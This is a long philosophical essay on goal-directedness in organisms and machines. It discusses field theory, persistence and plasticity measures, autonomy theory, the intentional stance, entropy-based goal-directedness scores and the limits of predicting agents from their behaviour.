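In *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, the biologist McShea (2023) explains plasticity and persistence by what surrounds a system. On this theory, which he has developed since 2012, a goal-directed entity moves inside a larger "field" that directs it. For example, a sea turtle returns to the beach where it hatched by following the earth's magnetic field. If a current carries the turtle off course, it can still use the field to find the direction of the beach. The turtle's brain is essential, but could not guide it there without this information. A torpedo depends in the same way on the sound spreading from a ship.

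A field in this sense is any physical structure that acts over a wide area and stays stable long enough to guide what moves inside it. Markers that lead ships into a harbor are a field, unlike a billiard ball that strikes another. A field's effect also depends on what is moving through it. A neon sign outside a restaurant draws drivers to the restaurant and moths to the sign, while coyotes avoid both.

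This account avoids backward causation because the field is already present when the entity moves. McShea agrees with the 1943 account about how a torpedo works, but thinks its focus on the torpedo's internal circuits obscures the importance of the sound outside. He does not define goal-directedness, but he claims that all known goal-directed systems have this structure and that the alternatives would be impractical. For example, a car could in principle follow a stored list of every turn of the wheel, but one small error would ruin the journey.

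Unlike Mayr, McShea concludes that much of evolution is goal-directed. Rails from Madagascar settled the island of Aldabra, where there were probably no predators, and became flightless. They died out when the sea covered the island. After it emerged again, the same species recolonized it and again became flightless. McShea treats the island's ecology as a field that directed the lineage toward flightlessness both times. He accepts that this only restates natural selection, but he wants to show that selection has the same structure as other goal-directed processes. However, the example does not answer Mayr's objection that selection has no future goal.

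### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food without being able to steer toward it. It swims roughly straight for a while, which biologists call a run, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. If a run happens to take it toward a higher concentration of a chemical that attracts it, more of the receptors on its surface bind that chemical. This weakens a signal inside the cell that triggers tumbling, so the run lasts longer. If the run takes it toward a lower concentration, it soon tumbles again. The receptors gradually adjust to the new level, so the bacterium responds mainly to whether the concentration is rising.

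A small difference in run length is enough to move a bacterium toward the source of a gradient. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometers a second, and its runs last 1.1 seconds up the gradient and 1 second down it. After 50 runs each way, it has swum 1,100 micrometers up and 1,000 down, so it is 100 micrometers closer to the source.

In field theory, the chemical gradient is the field. Without it, runs in every direction would last equally long on average, so McShea is right that information about where the food is must come from outside the bacterium. But the bacterium's internal machinery determines whether it goes up or down the gradient, and therefore what its goal is. If a rising concentration made the bacterium tumble sooner, the same gradient would lead it away from the food.

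### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, proposed a measure of each property. Persistence is

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*),

where *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number of moves toward the goal, and *R* is the proportion that would go toward the goal by chance. On an open line *R* is 0.5. Random movement scores 0 on average, and an entity that always moves toward the goal scores 1.

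Plasticity, *Q*, is 1/*S*, where *S* is how much longer the path to the goal gets, on average, for each extra unit of starting distance. If an entity always goes straight to the goal, *S* and *Q* are both 1. If each extra unit of distance adds two units to the path, *Q* is 0.5.

Lee and McShea applied the measures to recordings of *E. coli* in a channel with a gradient of an attractive chemical. In one part of the channel, 14,510 of 27,803 half-second moves (52.2 percent) went up the gradient, which gives a persistence of 0.044. Most of the channel gave similar values. Plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on which line across the channel they chose as the goal. They also asked a person to touch a metal plate with one finger to find a heat source hidden under it. Over 40 trials, his persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances, and his plasticity was 0.18.

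Lee and McShea warn against concluding that either the person or the bacterium is more goal-directed, because the tasks were so different, but they do conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. The evidence for independence is weaker than it appears, because they measured plasticity only for bacteria that reached the goal line while the camera was following them. They doubt that this systematically biased the result, but bias seems likely, since bacteria on long, winding paths had less chance of being counted. Even randomly swimming bacteria would look fairly direct if only quick arrivals were counted.

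The measures also require someone to specify the goal in advance. Lee and McShea chose the goal lines arbitrarily, and the bacteria were not seeking any one line more than another. The measures don't apply to escape, as when a rabbit runs from a fox, and they would be hard to apply to goals inside a person's head.

### Is a marble slightly goal-directed?

Without Heylighen's energy condition, every stable system would count as goal-directed to some degree, because it has an attractor. McShea accepts this for a ball in a bowl, which he thinks has a very simple form of goal-directedness. He thinks we would find this more natural if we didn't know Newton's explanation of gravity.

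Allowing degrees is not a defect in itself, since many useful properties have no sharp lower limit, and it removes the need to keep adding conditions to exclude Bedau's pendulums. But the scale should then put the marble near the bottom. In a bowl of thick syrup, the marble rolls straight down from any starting point. Every move is toward the goal and no path is longer than necessary, so the marble scores 1 for both persistence and plasticity, while the bacteria scored about 0.04 for persistence. Ranking by basin size works no better, because a marble in a large enough bowl can recover from disturbances that would kill any animal.

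Lee and McShea designed their measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, so the marble does not refute them. It does show that anyone who counts all stable systems as goal-directed by degrees needs a different measure. McShea suggests also considering the complexity of the field and how precisely an entity can follow its path. Cool and colleagues suggest using the structure of the basin, but leave open whether this would give a general measure. Until someone develops one, there is little basis for saying that the marble is less goal-directed than the bacterium.

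### Goals that nothing outside marks

Fields explain a turtle's journey better than they explain a search for something that gives no signal. In the heat experiment, the person felt warmth only within about four grid units of the source. Farther away he still did better than chance, partly because he avoided the edges of the plate and tried new places. The visible edges didn't indicate where the heat was, even if they count as a field, and he was searching because someone had asked him to.

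A young male zebra finch learns his father's song by practicing it thousands of times. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from neurons in the bird's brain that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. These neurons were more active when an attempt came closer to the father's song. The bird was comparing his singing with a standard he had already learned, so his father did not have to be singing at the time. Similarly, nothing in a mammal's surroundings marks 37 degrees as the temperature its body should maintain.

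In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) answer by distinguishing goal-directedness from self-directedness. A field has to be outside the thing it directs, but both can be inside the same organism. An organism directs itself when fields inside it guide its parts, and its agency increases with the number of these fields and how deeply they are nested. On this view, the remembered song might be a large pattern of brain activity that directs the smaller parts involved in singing.

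That may be how the finch's brain works, but the reply makes the theory much less informative. The turtle's field is easy to identify and measure separately from the turtle. If any larger structure inside an organism can be a field, then saying that a field directs the song is close to saying, as Nagel does, that the song depends on how the organism is organized. Elsewhere, Babcock and McShea make the more modest claim that explanations of goal-directedness need fields alongside mechanisms, which is easier to accept.

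Attractors explain the regulation of body temperature better, because the way a system changes can determine an attractor without reference to anything outside the system. They don't help much with the cat at the empty mousehole, because the cat's present state may lead only to more waiting and it isn't getting closer to catching a mouse.

### Must a goal-directed system be able to go wrong?

The bacteria experiment used a chemical that *E. coli* cannot digest. The bacteria still moved up its gradient, and each move counted as a success under the measures, even though it was a mistake if the bacteria's goal was food.

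Hill and colleagues think the possibility of mistakes is central to goal-directedness. A goal-directed action can happen too early or too late, be too weak or too strong, or be aimed at the wrong thing. They trace many mistakes to the use of "markers", physical signs that usually accompany whatever an organism needs to respond to. For example, the cells that start blood clots detect injury only indirectly, by responding to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that a damaged blood vessel exposes. Fatty deposits in an artery can present the same sequence when there is no injury, and the resulting clot may block the artery.

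Hill and colleagues use the worm *C. elegans* to argue against field theory. The worm feeds on bacteria and finds them by smell, but some harmful bacteria smell like food. Worms that approach these bacteria can learn to avoid the odor. The bacteria have not changed, so Hill and colleagues conclude that the worm's behavior is directed by its response to the odor and not by the field. McShea can answer part of this, because he already holds that a field's effect depends on the thing inside it, and learning changes the worm. But this doesn't explain why it was a mistake for the worm to approach the harmful bacteria the first time. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) makes a related criticism, that theories like McShea's try to explain the ends of living things using only facts that involve no standard of right or wrong.

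The philosophers Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy had used immune disease to raise a similar problem for Nagel. In autoimmune disease, the immune system can persistently attack the body's own cells. If we judge a process's goal only by where the process tends, destroying those cells seems to be the goal. Hill and colleagues answer that the goal is still to destroy infections, and that the immune system has misidentified the cells because their markers look the same as those of infections.

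This is a sensible description of the disease, but it assumes that we already know the immune system's goal. Hill and colleagues start from the premise that organisms have survival goals, and they refer to a goal in their definition of a marker. We therefore can't use the possibility of mistakes to explain what it is to have a goal. This is no objection to their project, because they set out to describe goal-directedness before explaining it, but an explanation needs another source for its standard of correctness.

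Markers may still help to separate goal-directed systems from marbles. A marble responds directly to the slope and gravity, which also carry it down, so one that gets stuck on a ledge has failed to reach the bottom without mistaking the ledge for anything. A bacterium responds to a chemical that usually indicates food, and a thermostat responds to the temperature at its sensor, which usually indicates the temperature of the room. Both can go wrong when the marker no longer matches what it usually indicates, as when someone holds a candle near the thermostat. The Lenia creatures are harder to classify, because they turn in response to a milder form of the disturbance that can kill them.

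## Must a goal belong to the system that pursues it?

If someone holds a candle near a thermostat in a cold room, the thermostat switches off the heating. We call this a mistake because somebody wanted the room warm, but the mistake does not harm the thermostat. A bacterium that swims toward a chemical it cannot digest, by contrast, wastes energy it needs to stay alive. Philosophers say that an artifact has an extrinsic purpose, which its maker or user gives it, while an organism has an intrinsic purpose, which is its own. Feedback, compensation and programs explain how a system reaches an end, but several philosophers have objected that they do not explain what makes the end the system's own.

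Comparing an altered torpedo with an altered bacterium shows the force of this objection. If a technician swapped two wires in a torpedo so that it turned toward the quieter side, it would steer away from ships as reliably as it used to steer toward them. We would call it broken, but only because the navy wanted it to hit ships. If a mutation reversed a bacterium's response to food, the bacterium would swim away from food and starve. Something would have gone wrong for the bacterium even if nobody had any plans for it.

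### An end without an agent

Nahas draws a general argument from philosophers in the German and French traditions who criticized cybernetics in the 1950s and 1960s, mainly Hans Jonas, Georges Canguilhem, and Canguilhem's student Gilbert Simondon. He uses "agent" to mean something that can have goals of its own. Without an agent, he argues, we cannot say where a purposive system's boundaries lie, which of its end states is the goal, or what counts as failure.

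Jonas asked where the purpose is when a pilot steers a ship. We ordinarily place it in the pilot, not in a purposive whole made up of pilot and ship. If an automatic device replaces the pilot, the cybernetic account places the purpose in the whole assembly of sensors, rudder and the connection between them. But the device does what the pilot did, so the account should treat the two cases alike. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby held a similar view. Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, quotes his view that organism and environment form a single system and that the line between them is partly conceptual and "to that extent arbitrary". An arbitrary boundary is a problem if we want to know whose goal the ship's course serves, though not if we only want to predict the course.

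Steering also leads to a chain of results. A torpedo reaches a ship, explodes and sinks it. Its goal seems to be the sinking, but its feedback loop has stopped working by then. A pilot holds a heading to reach a port, but a feedback analysis of the heading leaves out the port. If the pilot is only following orders, we have to ask what the commander wants, and perhaps who gives the commander orders. Jonas thought this regress ends only with somebody's "ultimate concerns".

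The 1943 paper compared a patient whose hand swings wildly while carrying a glass with a badly damped machine. Jonas replied that the patient's tremor is a failure because the patient is trying to drink, whereas the machine's swings are just what a machine built that way does. A thermostat's dial partly answers Jonas, since a thermostat set to 20 degrees has failed if the room is at 25. But if the dial slips to 25, the thermostat has acquired a new goal. Nahas makes the same point about Mayr's genetic program, arguing that a mutation that changes the instructions also changes the goal, however disastrous the result. Canguilhem concluded that only living things can be diseased. In his view, a sick organism is one that can cope with fewer changes in its surroundings, not one that departs from the average.

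The argument about failure seems the most damaging of these. We still think people have goals even when it is unclear where their tools end or which result of an action they were after. But if a system's goal changes whenever its mechanism breaks, we cannot distinguish pursuing one goal badly from pursuing another well.

Jonas's own answer starts from metabolism. Unlike a stone, which goes on existing without doing anything, an organism has to keep taking in matter and energy and rebuilding itself, or it dies. He concluded that its basic goal is to exist. This account provides an agent, a goal and a standard of failure. Simondon added that stability is only a means for an organism, because living things also grow and develop new internal structures when the old ones no longer serve them.

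Jonas argued that we see purpose in metabolism because we know from our own case what it is to strive, and that a disembodied observer would miss it. His argument is therefore a poor basis for explaining purpose without a mind, since it relies on a mind's experience to detect purpose in a bacterium. Later writers have tried to find other evidence for his conclusion that metabolism is purposive.

### Continued existence as a goal

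In 1972 the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as networks of processes that continually regenerate the network and set its boundary. They called this autopoiesis, or self-production, and their main example was the cell. The description resembles Jonas's, but Maturana and Varela thought talk of purpose was unnecessary because the processes explain everything the cell does. Varela changed his mind late in life, after reading Jonas, but as Nahas observes, the theory of how organisms are organized stayed the same. Someone can therefore accept that an organism produces itself and still deny that it has a goal.

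The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, working with several colleagues, developed a theory of autonomy from Kant's idea that the parts of an organism produce and maintain one another. The theory begins with constraints, which direct a process but stay the same while it lasts. The cylinder of a car engine, for example, makes burning gas push a piston instead of spreading in every direction. A set of constraints has "closure" if each one depends on at least one other in the set, and at least one other depends on it. In a cell, the membrane keeps enzymes together, and some of those enzymes make material for the membrane. A car does not have closure, because the engine's work does not rebuild the cylinder.

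Mossio and Bich (2014) argue in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* that a living system determines itself, because the effects of its activity help to determine the conditions under which it exists. Its goal is to go on existing, and the function of each part is what it contributes to that goal. A heart pumps and makes thumping sounds, but only the pumping helps to maintain the body that maintains the heart. This account does not rely on future causes or a history of natural selection, but it does require more than a circle of causes. Nahas reports that Mossio and Bich exclude the weather cycle because it does not form a coherent unity whose activity helps to make the cycle possible.

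Some critics still think theories of this type attribute purpose to too many systems. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) argues that autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction's own products speed it up, has the defining features of autopoiesis but no purpose. Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, also require a purposive process to do work against what would otherwise happen, for the benefit of some recipient. Sugar spreading through tea by itself does not meet this requirement, but a person stirring the tea does, even though stirring only brings the same equilibrium sooner.

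Deacon and García-Valdecasas also suggest how such work could begin without a mind. Many self-organizing processes use up the conditions that sustain them. But if the waste of one is an ingredient another needs, the two can keep each other from stopping. Each process then depends on conditions outside itself, but the pair supplies those conditions. This is their answer to Babcock and McShea, who hold that outside fields direct everything and that no purpose is intrinsic.

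The autonomy theory may also be too narrow, since the only goal it allows is the system's own survival. Salmon die from the effort of swimming upriver to spawn, and people smoke or whistle, though none of this seems to help them survive. A defender can sometimes find an indirect contribution to survival in such behavior. Other theorists have proposed that habits sustain themselves much as organisms do, and so have goals of their own. Nahas objects that the goal of waving to a waiter would then be the ability to wave again, and that this goal would belong to the habit instead of the person. On the habit view, the best example of an action would be alien hand syndrome, in which a person's hand acts against the person's will.

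### Agency in how organisms use their surroundings

The philosopher Denis Walsh treats agency as something we can observe. On his ecological account, an organism has a repertoire of things it can do, and its surroundings offer opportunities, which the psychologist James Gibson called affordances. The organism is an agent if it adjusts what it does to these opportunities in ways that reliably lead to a goal. William James had illustrated this kind of adjustment by contrasting Romeo with iron filings. If a card lies between the filings and a magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card, but if a wall stands between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo finds another way around. He would have taken different steps if he had loved somebody else.

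Walsh thinks goals explain behavior through this dependence of means on ends. It resembles the dependence of effects on causes but is not causal, so the goal does not have to act backward in time. We also don't need to know how the agent works inside to explain its behavior this way. His colleague Fermin Fulda compares agency to viscosity, which physicists use to explain how a fluid flows without describing its molecules.

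This account can treat spawning as a goal in its own right, even though it kills the salmon. But it assumes goals without explaining what makes something a goal. It also has to exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Nahas compares the marble with a mouse heading for cheese at the bottom of the bowl. The mouse might get scared and jump out, while the marble can only roll down. If determinism is true, this mouse in this situation may have had no alternative either. Nahas answers that a mouse is still the kind of thing that can have other goals. That distinguishes mice from marbles, but it would also put a machine that switches between several targets in the same category as the mouse.

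Nahas adds that an agent's goals fit together into a way of life. A squirrel buries acorns, fights off rivals and climbs trees to escape dogs, and these activities together make up the life of a squirrel. The machine that switches targets has several goals, but they do not fit together into a way of life.

### Who benefits?

Bedau argues that the marble lacks value. He imagines an animal that balances using an organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. This marble moves just as it would in any other bowl, but it has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system because what it does is good for the animal. A marble and bowl that someone uses to test whether a surface is steady also serve a goal, in this case the user's. Being part of a larger, more complicated system would not be enough to give the marble a purpose, since a solar system can contain many parts that settle into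 equilibrium without having one.

According to Bedau, something can be good for a thing only if the thing has interests that do not depend on what others value. Water is good for a plant in this sense. A steady supply of water also sustains the whirlpool in a draining bath, but it is not good for the whirlpool, which cannot be better or worse off. Bedau says that explaining why would require a theory of value, which he does not offer. This is a serious gap, because the plant and the whirlpool both depend on water. The autonomy theory could fill it by basing interests on self-maintenance, but then most of the explanation would come from self-maintenance.

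Bedau's condition is also weaker than Jonas's, because the benefit can go to someone else. He counts a steam engine with a governor as goal-directed because it benefits the people who use it. In a note he adds that it may be enough for an appropriate person to have believed or intended the system to be of value. Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon, which targets innocent people against its designer's intentions, is a difficult case for this view. If nobody benefits from the pursuit or intended it, Bedau would have to say that hitting these people is not the weapon's goal, even though it pursues them.

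### Machines that reorganize themselves

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could simply reply that ownership of a goal makes no difference to behavior. They had claimed only that one analysis of behavior fits both organisms and machines. A captain whose ship is being chased by a torpedo does not need to know whose goal it is pursuing. Some cyberneticians claimed more. At one of their postwar Macy Conferences, the physiologist Ralph Gerard complained that the group had first made its comparisons in an "as if" spirit but had come to treat them as fact. Jonas's objections do not refute Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's more modest claim, but that claim does not explain why hunger is the patient's concern while the torpedo's course is only the navy's.

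Ashby gave a more ambitious reply. An organism has what he called essential variables, such as temperature and pulse rate, which must stay within limits for it to survive. Ordinary feedback corrects small deviations. If an essential variable leaves its limits anyway, a second feedback loop keeps changing how the system responds until the variable stays within them. Ashby called such a system ultrastable.

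Suppose someone crosses the wires of a heater, so that it gives off more heat as the room gets warmer. With an ordinary thermostat, the room would keep getting hotter. An ultrastable heater with limits of 15 and 30 degrees would start switching to other connections once the room passed 30, and would stop when it reached one that kept the room within the limits.

Barandiaran and Moreno, following Jonas, complained that early cybernetics left out internal norms. Šekrst argues that essential variables supply them. The limits on an essential variable are inside the system, and crossing them triggers a reorganization whatever is happening outside. This is a good answer to the problem of the broken mechanism. The ultrastable heater does not acquire a new goal when its wires are crossed, because it discards that wiring and searches for wiring that works.

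It is less clear that the limits are the heater's own. An animal that gets too hot dies, but a room at 35 degrees would not damage the heater, and its builder could have chosen other limits. Maturana and Varela in effect made the system's own unity the essential variable, and Šekrst likewise relies on self-production to generate the limits that ultrastability protects. An engineer could partly meet this condition by building a robot that reorganizes itself whenever its battery runs low, since an empty battery would stop everything the robot does. The robot would still not make its own parts, but its limits would no longer be entirely the builder's choice.

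### Is survival just another end state?

Defenders of cybernetics can also fairly ask why survival should be a bacterium's goal, since a bacterium tends to stay alive but also to give off waste and, eventually, to die. Autonomy theorists answer that the bacterium exists because of what it does. The philosopher Luca Corti, whose argument Nahas reports, replies that this shows only that the bacterium will cease to exist if it does not act in certain ways. Nothing follows about what it ought to do unless its existence already has some value. An observer who names survival as the goal would then be choosing one end state among several, much as the navy chose the ship.

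López-Díaz and Gershenson agree that a preferred state is not enough for agency if an observer can pick it. But they hold that a cell generates its own norms, whereas a user imposes the thermostat's. They are right that the observer does not create the difference. A bacterium that stops repairing itself falls apart whether or not anyone is watching. This separates survival from waste, which the bacterium does not need to go on existing. Corti's objection still has some force, because needing something is different from aiming at it. A fire needs oxygen, but that alone does not give it the goal of getting oxygen.

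### A torpedo, a candle flame and a bacterium

The torpedo best fits the account in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943). That account implies that the torpedo pursues a ship in the same sense as a bacterium pursues food, although the torpedo destroys itself when it succeeds. Autonomy theorists can say that the goal is really the navy's, and Bedau can say that the torpedo has a goal because it serves the navy. But both must accept that the navy's wishes play no part in any turn the torpedo makes once it is running. If the navy disbanded after the launch, the torpedo would still hit the ship. Likewise, a computer program, including a trained AI system, can keep working toward a result after its users have lost interest.

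A candle flame melts the wax and draws in the air that it burns, so it helps keep itself burning. Autonomy theorists therefore have a harder time excluding it than excluding the torpedo. Mossio and Bich require a network of constraints that depend on one another, which a flame seems to lack, since it does not make its wick. But they call the status of simpler self-organizing systems controversial. Deacon and García-Valdecasas could exclude the flame because it uses up its fuel, though a colony of bacteria in a closed dish does that too. Bedau would presumably treat it like the whirlpool and rely on the same unexplained judgment about interests. Walsh can exclude it more easily, because a flame has no repertoire. Cyberneticians can exclude the flame if feedback requires a signal, but not if regaining its shape after a draft is enough.

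Everyone counts the bacterium as goal-directed, but they disagree about its goal. According to the feedback account, its goal is to reach a higher concentration of some chemical, and it succeeds even if the chemical is useless to it. According to the autonomy theory, its goal is to stay alive, so swimming toward the useless chemical is a mistake. That is a better description, but the theory has trouble with cell division, which replaces one bacterium with two and does nothing to keep the original alive. Walsh can count feeding and dividing as separate goals. But a bacterium searching for food only swims and tumbles, a repertoire about as small as that of a torpedo that circles when it loses its target and resumes the chase when it finds the target again. If the search alone makes the bacterium an agent, it is hard to see how Walsh can exclude the torpedo without appealing, as Jonas did, to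 what the bacterium stands to lose.

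## Is goal-directedness a fact about a system or a way of describing it?

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote in 1943 that purposeful behavior "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, but they left open how much depends on the interpreter. Nagel shared the doubt that goal-directedness has an objective basis. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* quotes his further point that people may often classify the same system differently, depending on their perspective and starting assumptions. If he was right, the dispute over whether a torpedo's goal is its own may have no answer, because the torpedo has a goal only under some descriptions.

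### Goals as tools for prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of goals as part of how we describe things. He distinguished three ways of predicting a system's behavior. From the physical stance, we use its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it works as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires and expect it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. Someone playing against a strong chess program practically has to take the intentional stance, because nobody can work out the program's next move from its circuits during a game. The player can still predict that it will take an undefended queen.

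According to Okasha, Dennett thinks it is a mistake to ask whether behavior, even a person's, really comes from beliefs and desires. For Dennett, the only question is whether the intentional stance is useful. Some attributions are still better than others, since a player who assumes that a chess program wants to lose its queen will predict its moves badly.

Okasha asks whether statements about goals in biology are objective facts, products of an anthropomorphic bias, or heuristics that help biologists without being literally true. He doubts that goal-directed processes form a natural kind, meaning a class whose members have something important in common apart from our interest in them. Biologists rarely use the term "goal-directed", although they use "function" all the time. The supposed members also differ greatly. Knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog doesn't help us understand how a salmon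 finds the stream where it hatched. Psychologists have also found that people, from an early age, see purposes where there are none, so perhaps these processes seem alike only because they all remind us of someone trying to do something.

The psychological evidence that we tend to see too many purposes is a reason for caution, but it does not show that we are wrong about the salmon. The variety of mechanisms is a better argument, but only against the idea that one mechanism explains every case.

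Okasha gives an example of anthropomorphic bias. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and they seem to study the terrain and plan a route before setting out. Experiments have shown that the spider instead chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule based on horizontal lines in its field of view. Crediting it with a plan was a mistake, but it still reaches its prey by a roundabout path, so the experiments are not evidence against its having a goal.

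Okasha also shows that the usefulness of a heuristic can depend on facts about the system it describes. Evolutionary biologists often treat an organism as an agent trying to survive and reproduce. This works because most of its traits evolved to serve that one end, which Okasha calls unity of purpose. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. Being eaten gets the fluke into the sheep, where it needs to be, but kills the ant. A biologist who treated the infected ant as a single agent would therefore misunderstand its behavior.

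### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. The score is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse sees where the cheese is and then moves left or right. A utility function represents the goal by giving each outcome a number, here 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The mouse's policy gives the probability of each choice in each situation.

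The utility function alone does not predict how often the mouse will succeed, because a mouse could want cheese and be bad at getting it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the mouse could have. For each level, they take the policy that is otherwise as random as possible, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and its skill. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and they call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness. In this example the predicted probability of going toward the cheese is

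*q* = *e*^*β* / (*e*^*β* + *e*^−*β*),

where *β* represents skill. If *β* is 0, the mouse in effect flips a coin. As *β* increases, *q* approaches 1, and if *β* is negative, the mouse tends to avoid the cheese. The score uses whichever *β* predicts the mouse's actual choices best.

Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 90 percent of the time. The best *β* is about 1.1, which makes *q* equal to 0.9. To score this prediction, we average the logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice the mouse made, then subtract the same average for a coin flip. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The prediction averages

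0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.47,

and the coin flip averages −1, so the score is about 0.53 bits.

| How often the mouse goes toward the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 |

The last mouse scores as high as the one that reaches the cheese 90 percent of the time, because avoiding the cheese so reliably is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such mice negative scores instead.

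The score does not change if we measure utility in different units, and it is 0 for any outcome the system cannot affect. The highest possible score increases with the number of choices, from 1 bit for one perfect choice between two options to 10 bits for ten such choices. The score therefore measures how much evidence there is for a goal rather than how strongly the system pursues it.

A marble in a bowl also scores very well. If we treat its first movement as a choice between left and right, it always moves toward the bottom and earns the full bit. Dennett could answer that physics predicts the marble just as well, so the intentional stance gains us nothing. The score doesn't test this, because it compares the goal only with random choice, not with physics. MacDermott and colleagues mention an earlier method, from Laurent Orseau and his coauthors, that does include a rival explanation.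 It estimates the probability that a system is a goal-directed agent rather than "just a device".

The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If the outcomes are the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because we can say its goal is to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring goals about something other than the actions, such as where the mouse ends up.

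### Too many goals, and mazes without a wrong turn

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that no such measure can be objective. One of their objections is that we can always describe a goal more coarsely or more finely. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese in a maze might be after that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. If the maze contains only one piece, all these goals predict the same moves and get the same score.

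One of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments shows how this can happen. They simulated an agent that had to reach a goal region on a grid while avoiding a cliff, and gave it policies that were optimal for regions of one to four squares. As the region grew, the score for the true goal fell, because more policies would have done well by that standard. They also had a program search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves. The score for that function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares of the region, and the narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicted its moves better than the true goal did.

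A different experiment could have separated these two goals, for instance by starting the agent closer to the other squares. Adding a second piece of cheese would show whether the mouse cares which piece it gets. But no set of experiments will separate every pair of goals, since we can always add another condition to a goal's description. For most purposes, this uncertainty is no worse than the uncertainty in other measurements. We can know that the mouse wants cheese without knowing whether it would accept every kind.

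Rajcic and Søgaard also describe mazes in which every choice is equally good. If there is no cheese, a mouse searching for it looks just like a mouse wandering about. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole cannot make a wrong turn. They object that the definition is too permissive, because any behavior is then optimal. But the formula gives both mice a score of 0, as Rajcic and Søgaard concede in a footnote for the maze without cheese. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for a goal does not show that there is none. Like Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole, the two mazes support that warning rather than the objection that the measure finds goals everywhere.

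The score is much harder to compute when several agents interact. Suppose two mice smell the same cheese, watch each other, and move at the same time. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer may depend on what the first mouse expects the second to do. The causal diagram then contains loops, which the original method does not allow. Game theory can handle some of these cases by making assumptions about how the mice reason, but the computation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem but a weak argument that the mice have no definite goals, because many facts about the world are too hard to compute.

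### Looking for the goal inside

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether one could identify a system's goal by examining its insides. They trained up to 1,000 small linear neural networks, each on one of two tasks. Each task was to separate two clouds of artificial data points that a straight boundary could divide. They then trained classifiers, called probes, to predict from a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned. Once they had enough networks for a reliable result, neither linear nor nonlinear probes did better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

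This conclusion goes well beyond the experiment. A network's weights determine how it responds to a given input, so if the two groups of networks sort points differently, their weights must differ, even though the probes failed to find the difference. Sorting points is also a poor example of pursuing a goal, since the network makes one decision per point and never has to recover from a disturbance. Researchers can also look beyond the weights. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internal activity while it worked and could recover the approximate location of its goal.

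Rajcic and Søgaard argue more convincingly that the environment partly defines a goal. If a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow, an observer cannot identify its goal from the mouse's insides alone. But this is a reason to examine the mouse and its surroundings together, and both can be investigated.

### What behavior cannot reveal

Observers who know what an agent is trying to achieve may still be unable to predict from its past behavior what it will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for an agent that moves to a new environment, under assumptions that favor the observer. The agent always chooses what it expects to work best, its expectations about the effects of its choices are correct in the environment where people have observed it, and the observer can measure the utility it is maximizing.

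Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The system's choices depend on its world model of how treatment, blood pressure and recovery affect one another. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree about everything anyone has observed, then suppose that patients start taking a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at one value. The table shows how often each treatment would work.

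| Patients | World model | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients | Either | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug | First | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug | Second | 80% | 40% |

For the original patients, the agent prefers treatment B whichever model it has. For patients on the second drug, it would still prefer B with the first model but would switch to A with the second model. We could not determine which it will choose from any number of observations of the original patients.

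Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when observers can rule out a decision after a change like this one. Roughly, this is easier if the new condition was already common in the original environment. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, observers cannot rule out any decision, however much data they have. Observers also cannot tell from behavior alone whether the agent regards its decisions as fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Any record of behavior is compatible with the agent expecting no difference.

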